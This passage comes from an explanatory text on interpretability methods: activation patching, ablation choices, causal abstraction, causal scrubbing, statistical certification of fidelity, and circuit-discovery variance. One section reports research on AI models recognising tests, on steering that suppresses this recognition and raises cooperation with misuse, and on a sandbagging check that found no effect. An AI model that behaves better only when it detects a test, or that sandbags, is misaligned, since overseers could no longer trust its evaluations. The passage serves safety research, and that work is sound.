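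Beckers's result about rerunning doesn't carry over to such environments. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for these problems, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if an altered history leads back to a state and action that really occurred, what happened next is evidence about the counterfactual. Lally and colleagues' bounds don't require choosing a single mechanism, but they assume no hidden confounders. Wide bounds at each step can also compound until they barely narrow down how a long episode would have ended.

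## Testing interventions on a model's internal activations

Rerunning a frozen model with one activation changed shows how that change affects one output. Researchers usually also want to know which parts of the network carry a fact or perform a step, and whether their account of the steps is right. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, is the basic experiment for both questions.

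### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and MLPs process the information at each word separately. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components a model uses to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses this example. The procedure is:

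1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. "The Eiffel Tower is in" is the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" is the corrupted one.
2. Choose a score. A common one is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".
3. Run the clean prompt, record the score and save the activations.
4. Run the corrupted prompt and record the score.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Record the score.
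6. Repeat step 5 for every component of interest.

The recovered fraction shows how far the swap moved the model back towards its clean behaviour:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −1 and the patched score is 2, the fraction is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%. The corrupted run favoured Rome by 1, and copying one activation made the model favour Paris by 2.

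These fractions needn't add up to 100%. If one component passes its information to another, patching either may recover the same 75%. Asiaee's version of the formula changes negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This suits his statistical method, but it hides any component that pushes the model away from the right answer.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several prompts that could be paired with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that store the language. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss a component that handles political leaders in general, because it does the same thing in both runs.

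### Restoring a component or removing it

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. A researcher can also do the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour.

Restoring a component and removing it can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and C produces the output. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one input, removing A alone doesn't change the output because B still works.

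| How C combines its inputs | Restoring one component finds | Removing one component finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

A component may also be sufficient to restore a prediction while doing little of the computation that produces it. In another invented circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved value brings back "Prize", because that value already includes the effect of the head's copying.

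Path patching is a finer test because the swap reaches only one chosen later component. Suppose changing component A changes the output, and a later component B reads from A. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely amplifies the result. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can distinguish these cases, because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

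### What to put in place of a removed activation

A researcher who removes an activation has to replace it with something, usually zero (zero ablation), the component's average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation).

A unit whose activation stays near 5 whatever the input carries no information about the prompt, but later layers may depend on that constant. Zero ablation could wreck the output and make the unit look important. The other two methods would leave it near 5 and show no effect.

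Suppose a unit is 1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones. If the reviews are evenly split, mean ablation sets the unit to 0, a value it never takes in normal use, which puts the network in an unfamiliar state. Resampling from a randomly chosen review always gives a value the unit normally takes, but half the time it leaves the unit unchanged, which lowers the average measured effect. Taking the replacement from a matched review of the opposite sentiment avoids both problems.

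Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing a component's activations with those from a matched prompt, rather than using zero or mean ablation. Mean ablation is a reasonable fallback when no good match exists. Anyone who claims that a component is "necessary" should state what replaced its activations, because the result may depend on the replacement.

### Interchange interventions

Finding important components doesn't establish what they compute. To test a proposed computation, a researcher can write it as a small causal model and check whether the network and the causal model respond to swaps in the same way. Geiger and colleagues developed this approach, called causal abstraction.

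Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a group of activations H, and then adds c. One interchange intervention works like this:

1. Pick a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. In the causal model, take S from the source and everything else from the base. This predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
3. In the network, copy H from the source run into the base run.
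4. Count a match if the network answers 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over many such pairs.

If H held only a, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and fail this test. With digits drawn at random, the wrong hypothesis would pass only when the two inputs had the same b, so its IIA would be 10%. If the researcher used only such pairs, its IIA would be 100%. An IIA score should therefore come with a description of how the researcher chose the swaps. Asiaee makes a similar point about causal models with many variables, where swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5.

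Swaps that shouldn't change the answer can also inflate the score. On a yes-or-no task, an edit that does nothing counts as correct whenever the predicted answer is the same as the base answer. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer controls for this.

### Learned alignments

A variable may not have its own group of activations. For example, the adding network might have two units, h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and output h₁. The base input gives (h₁, h₂) = (6, 0) and the source gives (15, 3). Copying h₁ from the source produces 15 and copying h₂ leaves the answer at 6, so neither swap gives the required 12.

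However, S is spread over both units, since h₁ + h₂ equals 2S and h₁ − h₂ equals 2c. If we take the sum from the source (18) and the difference from the base (6), the units become (12, 6) and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, swaps values along some of the rotated axes and measures how far the network's output is from the causal model's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce this error, keeping the network's weights frozen. The final IIA should come from inputs not used in the search. Lin and Liu mention one use of this method on the language model Alpaca-7B that found alignments with causal models containing two yes-or-no variables.

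A flexible search can succeed even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found "activity" related to human emotions. The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If IIA is 95% on the trained network and 93% on the random one, the high score is probably due mostly to the search. Even if the trained network scores much higher, a rival explanation might do equally well.

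### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test predicted changes. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes all the swaps that should leave the behaviour alone and checks whether it survives. For the input (1, 2, 3) and the original hypothesis about H:

1. H should matter only through a + b, so replace it with its value from another input where a + b = 3, such as (3, 0, 8).
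2. The part that carries c should matter only through c, so replace it with its value from another input where c = 3, such as (7, 4, 3).
3. The hypothesis gives no role to anything else, so replace the remaining activations with values from random inputs.
4. Check whether the answer is still 6, and repeat over many inputs.

If H really held only a, step 1 would put a 3 in H and step 3 would scramble b. The network would then answer 6 only when the random b was 0, which would happen about 10% of the time. A hypothesis therefore scores worse under scrubbing if it leaves out a component that matters.

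Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same idea for the "Nobel Peace" circuit. One path gets its activations from "Nobel" followed by a random word, and the other gets them from a random word followed by "Peace". The model should still predict "Prize".

Scrubbing is less effective at catching unnecessary detail in a claim. Someone who claimed that H stores a and b separately would allow only replacements with the same a and the same b. Those also have the same sum, so the claim would pass even though the network keeps only the sum. An interchange intervention that tried to change a and b separately could expose the error.

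### Results that depend on the metric and the corruption

In 2022, Meng and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in MLPs in its early-middle layers, based on experiments that added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name in a prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The measured effect peaked two to five times higher in those layers with noise than with replacement. The noise result could still be true, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak, but a claim about where a model stores facts should be tested with more than one kind of corruption.

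Meng and colleagues also patched several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers jointly produced a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. A joint patch measures the effect of the whole window and gives little information about any single layer in it.

The choice of score can matter as much. When Zhang and Nanda used the probability of the right answer, the last word-piece of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle ones. When they used the logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

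Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can hide the effect of a component that lowers it. GPT-2 Small can complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and researchers have found two attention heads that make the right name less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 3%. A harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 3 percentage points, barely more than the detection threshold of 2.7 points. The experiment missed one of the two heads when it measured probability but detected both when it measured the logit difference.

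The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 5 and "Rome" 9, and the patch lowers both to 4. The difference rises from −4 to 0, which looks like partial recovery, although the patch brought in no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately shows that both fell.

Even the choice of which word to corrupt changes the results. Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they found at most one of these heads, but when they changed the other two names, almost every technique found all three. Researchers can control for all these problems by repeating the test with several corruptions and scores and reporting every result, including conflicting ones.

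### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

Patching a subspace, which is a set of directions in activation space, changes only part of an activation. Learned alignments depend on this kind of patching. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A three-unit network similar to their illustration shows how. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore outputs x, which comes entirely from h₃. Nothing uses h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always zero.

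Suppose the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 5. The source is further than the base along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, so patching that direction adds 2 to each of these units. The base activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch recovers 100% of the source's answer, even though the third unit, which normally determines the answer, is still 1.

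Two controls catch the error here. The first is to patch the whole group of units that contains the direction. Copying both h₁ and h₂ gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching its whole group has none, the direction's effect is suspect. The second control is to split the direction into the part that affects the output through later weights and the part that doesn't, and patch only the part that does. Here that part is h₂, which is zero in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

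In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that good explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The first objection is right about directions that merely have an ignored part. In the toy network, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₃ has an ignored part but still works through h₃, the normal route. Patching only the part that later weights use still gives 5, so this direction passes the second control. Separating the two parts is harder in a large network, where what later layers use can depend on the input.

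### Later components that compensate

Removing an important component may have little effect because another takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 Small that become active when a researcher removes one of the heads that copy the right name. They also cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

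At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who treats the 0.6 as the head's whole contribution will underestimate it by 70%.

The control is to measure the effect twice, once with later components allowed to change and once with them held at their values from the original run. The second measurement recovers the full effect of 2. Path patching can make the second measurement by letting the edit reach only the output. Removing the head together with its suspected backups is another useful check.

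Both numbers are valid measures of the head's effect. Holding the backups fixed shows what the head contributed to the actual answer, and letting them respond shows what would have happened without the head. Similarly, Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would have broken it anyway. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs the second measurement, because the backups will be active after deployment too.

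### Edits that push activations outside their normal range

A network's weights developed in response to the activations that occurred during training. Editing activations can create a combination that never occurred during training, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the model normally works.

Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this with random noise. In normal runs, the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while noise left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name-copying heads gave a recovered fraction of 1.04 with swapped names and 0.49 with noise, so the same heads looked about half as important when the rest of the network was in an unnatural state.

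Taking replacement activations from matched prompts reduces the risk of putting the model in an unusual state, although combining activations from two real runs can still do so. Steering adds or removes a chosen direction, so its changes aren't taken from a real run. It helps to compare the edited activations with the range seen on ordinary text, try several intervention strengths, and test the edited model on unrelated tasks. *PatchBench* (2026) does the last check systematically. It applied four editing methods to four small models, using 50 failures that each model had actually produced, and measured side effects on similar prompts and MMLU questions.

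The standard control for steering is a random direction of equal length, but it is weak. Activation space has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction will often affect the output less than one the model uses for something. A larger effect than this control shows that the chosen direction matters, but its label could still be wrong. Stronger controls are directions for unrelated concepts and random directions scaled up until they reduce general accuracy as much as the chosen direction does.

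### Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. Developers now use these edits to check how safely a model would behave if it did not recognise a test, by suppressing its internal representation of being tested and seeing what changes.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early case from September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it recognised a test in about 13% of audit conversations. When Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

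Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment, in which suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. According to the third-party notes *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a further round. Suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and the edited Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than unedited Opus 4.6.

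Anthropic has used random vectors as controls in this line of work, which helps to rule out general disruption. Inferring how the model would act in deployment takes several more assumptions:

| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The edit reduces recognition of the test, not just talk about it | Train a model with a known tell, such as the section sign in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, and see whether the edit removes it |
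| Later layers don't restore the suppressed information | Look for it in the activations after the edited layer |
| The edit leaves other relevant abilities alone | Check whether the model still recognises harmful requests |
| The model still works normally | Compare with random and unrelated directions that cost the same accuracy |
| The test otherwise resembles deployment | Compare its prompts and tools with those in real traffic |

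The first assumption looks doubtful for Opus 4.6. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unstated awareness of them. Donnelly and colleagues' model likewise kept its section sign on most MMLU questions after being steered towards "deployment".

The method can work, though. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering vector during tests made the model behave as it did in deployment. They built the vector from the model before this training, so it couldn't simply have captured the habit they wanted to remove. They already knew how the model behaved in deployment, so they could check the inference directly. Developers testing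 a new model's willingness to help with misuse have no known answer to check against.

A negative result shows why the random controls matter. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* tested whether steering a model along a test-awareness direction makes it sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Moving from one end of the steering range to the other changed accuracy by 1.77 percentage points, less than the 5 points the experimenter had specified in advance. The change was also no larger than expected from the 24 random directions tried for comparison (p = 0.20). Without those directions, someone could have presented the small drop as evidence of sandbagging.

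"Being tested" may be more than one variable. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compared prompts that promised automatic grading with prompts that promised a human judge, and built a direction from the difference. Pushing Qwen3.6-27B towards automatic grading made its behaviour worse. A direction that mixes "someone is checking my ethics" with "a program is scoring my answer" could therefore improve or worsen the same model's behaviour, depending on the mixture.

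Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports readings from a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the model behaved well, and the decoded text described the exchange as a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the decoded text suggested that the model represented the conversation as a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. These readings suggest that recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but because they are associational, they can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised one.

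Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase in Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse after the edit. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the ordinary tests understate the risk. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious of real attackers, and the edit removed a defence that would be present in deployment. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same representation on real misuse attempts from deployment logs. If it is as active there as in the tests, that supports the second explanation, and the edited model gives a poor estimate of how the model treats real attackers. If it is nearly inactive there, the edited model gives the better estimate.

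## How many interventions to run and how to report the uncertainty

An interchange intervention accuracy of 94% might mean that a network and a causal model agreed after 940 of 1,000 swaps. Another 1,000 swaps would probably give a slightly different figure, because a sample only estimates the average over every input and swap the claim covers. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, makes that average explicit and bounds the error in the estimate.

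### The average behind the score

The estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For activation patching, it is the recovered fraction.

Changing either distribution changes θ, and extra runs can't correct for that. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then compressed a 512-unit layer to 256, 128 or 64 units in four ways. Each test copied some of the remaining units' values from one image's run into another's, in both the original and the compressed network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. When each unit's value had a 50% chance of being copied, the best compressed network scored 69% fidelity. At a 10% chance, that network scored 99%, and several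 others passed 90%.

The result also depends on the scoring method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The original study reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. The score could rise above 100% or fall below 0% depending on how Miller and colleagues removed the rest of the network.

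Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

### A number of runs fixed in advance

If a researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance and samples them independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

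|estimate − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

To keep the error below ε, the researcher therefore needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε². For an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

1. ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.6889.
2. 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008.
3. 3.6889 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,611.1, so the researcher needs 4,612 runs.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. For a match-or-mismatch score near 95%, the usual normal approximation gives only about 460 runs.

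The runs must be independent samples from the population the claim is about. The dataset for the GPT-2 Small circuit has 15 sentence templates, which a program fills with different names. Thousands of its prompts can give a precise score for those templates, but that precision doesn't extend to other templates.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often look at results as they arrive. Suppose a circuit's true recovery is exactly 90%, and a researcher checks an ordinary 95% interval after every 10 runs, planning to stop as soon as the whole interval lies above 90%. Each check adds a small chance of stopping on a false success. The 95% guarantee applies only to a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand.

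*Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that an experimenter who keeps going until a conventional test is significant is certain to get a false positive eventually. Real experiments end sooner, but repeated testing still produces too many false positives. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effects and tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests had a false positive rate far above 5%, while tests designed for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

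A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 95%. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and for any reason without losing the guarantee. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible checks, giving check n a share of 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²). The first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the experiment lasts.

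This flexibility requires wider intervals or more runs. After 4,612 runs, the simple sequence has an error limit of 0.048 instead of 0.02, and getting down to 0.02 takes about 31,000 runs. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes a better construction, whose intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones across a very large range of sample sizes.

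### Betting against each possible value

When a score is nearly always 1, a method that allows for the worst possible variation wastes runs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate value m for the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after n results has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)).

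Here λ sets the size and direction of each bet, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the result. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out m once the gambler reaches 20 units. The values of m that remain form a 95% confidence sequence.

With m = 0.90 and a constant bet of λ = 0.5, each match multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so 62 matches in a row are enough to rule out 0.90. A mismatch multiplies it by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about 12 matches. Asiaee's program, which adjusts its bets as results arrive, needed 64 runs to certify 90% fidelity for an uncompressed copy of the digit network, which always matches. The simple Hoeffding sequence needed 889 runs to certify the same copy.

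The table shows how many runs each method needed for 95% confidence in Asiaee's experiments. The digit networks kept 256 units and had a 10% swap probability. The GPT-2 Small tests restored attention heads in a corrupted run and measured recovery.

| Claim | Estimated score | Runs with betting | Runs with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network keeping the units that vary most: at least 90% | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
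| Digit network with merged units: at least 90% | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 |
| Digit network with merged units: at least 95% | 98.4% | 342 | 9,849 |
| GPT-2 Small, 13 heads: at least 90% | 97.2% | 102 | 1,875 |
| GPT-2 Small, 13 heads: at least 95% | 97.2% | 357 | More than 2,000 |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 heads: at least 90% | 96.4% | 110 | More than 2,000 |

Asiaee also checked the guarantee by repeating an evaluation 500 times under each of several conditions, including one with a check of the interval after every 10 runs. The betting intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, which suggests that they are wider than necessary.

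### Aimed tests, comparisons and choosing the best

A researcher who finds a few failures may want to run more tests like them, but the raw failure rate will then overstate how often the explanation fails. Suppose 10% of interventions in the original distribution are of a difficult kind on which the explanation fails half the time, and it fails on 2% of the rest. The true failure rate is 6.8%. If the researcher draws 70% of tests from the original distribution and the other 30% from the difficult kind alone, the raw failure rate rises to 19.8%.

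Importance weighting corrects this, just as inverse propensity weighting corrects a router's logs. Difficult interventions make up 10% of the target population but 37% of the tests, so each counts as 0.10 / 0.37 = 0.27 of a run. Each of the others counts as 0.90 / 0.63 = 1.43 runs, and the weighted failure rate is again 6.8%. No weight can exceed 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 as long as 70% of the tests still come from the original distribution.

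Targeting tests at likely failures didn't save runs in Asiaee's comparison, which repeated each condition five times. Showing that one compressed network had less than 70% fidelity took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling and 118 when a program used past failures to choose tests. Certifying 90% fidelity for another network took a median of 1,217 runs with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with targeting. A better reason to target tests is to collect failures worth studying.

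To compare two explanations, it helps to test both on the same inputs and interventions and analyse the difference on each run. Much of the variation then cancels, because an input that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. At a swap probability of 0.5, Asiaee found that merging units produced 3.3 percentage points fewer mismatches than deleting units at random. The Hoeffding error limit on that difference was 6.7 points, too wide to tell which was better. The betting method gave a limit of 1.6 points, narrow enough to favour merging.

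GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so if each gets its own 95% interval, about seven of those intervals could miss the true value. If the head with the highest score is then chosen as the best, that score is also likely to be partly due to luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many uncorrected tests on an untrained network produced "significant" correlations between its activations and the sentiment of film reviews.

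The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability of 0.05 equally among the 144 candidate heads. With a sample size fixed in advance and an error limit of 0.02, this raises the requirement from 4,612 to 10,824 runs per head. Choosing a head using one set of prompts and then measuring it on new ones often takes fewer runs, because it requires only one interval.

### What the certificate leaves out

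A narrow interval doesn't show that the score measures the right thing or that the explanation is correct. In Asiaee's GPT-2 Small experiment, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all received a 90% certificate, so the certificate can't be used to determine which of them, if any, is the model's actual mechanism.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same search method. A common faithfulness score ranked the circuit that behaved worse on new data higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. If the score itself is flawed, more runs won't correct the ranking.

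A circuit with a high score can also contain two mechanisms rather than one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 92% on addition and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found from addition alone scored −17% on the box questions, and one found from the box questions alone scored 12% on addition.

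Averages can also hide rare failures. A fidelity of 99% still allows one mismatch in 100, and all the mismatches could occur on the kind of input that matters most. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a stricter standard that requires proof that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a small neighbourhood. Circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs met this standard much less often than circuits chosen with proofs, but the proofs took longer.

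### How much discovered circuits vary

Asiaee's intervals are for a fixed circuit. Researchers usually find circuits with an automated search, which scores the connections between components (edges) on a sample of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A different sample can produce a different circuit. The usual measure of overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50 / 150 = 33%.

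Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on 100 resampled datasets for each of three tasks and three models. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Changing the search settings could alter the circuit more than resampling did. On one task, two versions of the same method returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three. The circuits vary partly because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean when the researchers calculated it exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used a fast approximation.

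Better approximations can remove some of this noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed one that gave equal or higher overlap between circuits found on resampled data. But the circuits still depended on wording. When GPT-2 Small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, it used almost completely different circuits for two groups of sentence templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist.

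Rai and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as the same question about two people or three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one variant's circuit worked on the other, and in 7, neither did. They counted a drop in score as a failure only if it was larger than resampling the 200 test prompts could easily cause, typically about 5.6 points.

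Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small, using the task of identifying who receives something, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers were responsible and how large the circuit was, like one a company might file under the EU AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement named early layers, and the second most common named late ones. When Mahale compared only the layers, and only among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, and it weights every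 combination equally, although analysts would choose some far more often than others.

Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found when it varied the inputs within a task. That doesn't seem to explain Mahale's result, because Mahale's circuits agreed in function barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

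### Reporting the result

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *CircuitKIT* (2026) measures overlap across three resamples by default, which is enough for a rough warning. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs the search on many random subsamples and identifies the components whose place in the circuit provably would not change after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The method leaves the other components undecided.

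A report on a patching experiment could read as follows, with invented details:

"We sampled prompts at random from the dataset's 15 templates and restored 13 heads in runs on matched corrupted prompts. This recovered at least 95% of the logit difference on average, after we limited each prompt's recovery to between 0% and 100%. This lower bound comes from a 95% confidence sequence, which we stopped after 400 runs. We had chosen the heads from 20 candidate sets using separate prompts. Repeating the search on 100 resampled datasets gave an average overlap of 62%, so we don't claim that these are the only heads involved."

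## Whether the tests single out one explanation

Repeated searches for a circuit often return different circuits. If each result is a noisy estimate of one right answer, more prompts will help. But several circuits may fit equally well even with unlimited data, and then the tests can't single out one as the mechanism.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this happens with a tiny network. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. Its output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce this result.

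There are four candidate circuits: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. The usual test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. The circuit with neither node always gives 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three match the full network, as the first row of the table shows. The remaining rows fix one node at a chosen value. Leaving a node out of a circuit implies that changing that node has no effect.

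| Intervention | Full network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here that preference excludes the only circuit that is right in every row and leaves A and B tied. No other rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

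Intervening on single nodes does single out one circuit. Setting node A to 1 rules out circuit B, and setting it to 0 rules out circuit A, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. Setting node A to 1 is the same as copying its value from a run where X is 1, so interchange interventions include this test. Adding interventions can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, the pathways that matter may change from input to input, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

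### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

When every possible subnetwork was run on its own, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 readings of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations, or 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

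Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to the network. XOR of a and b can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and these have different intermediate steps. They took these two algorithms and searched for places in the network that could hold their intermediate values. After removing redundant alignments, they found 159 with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

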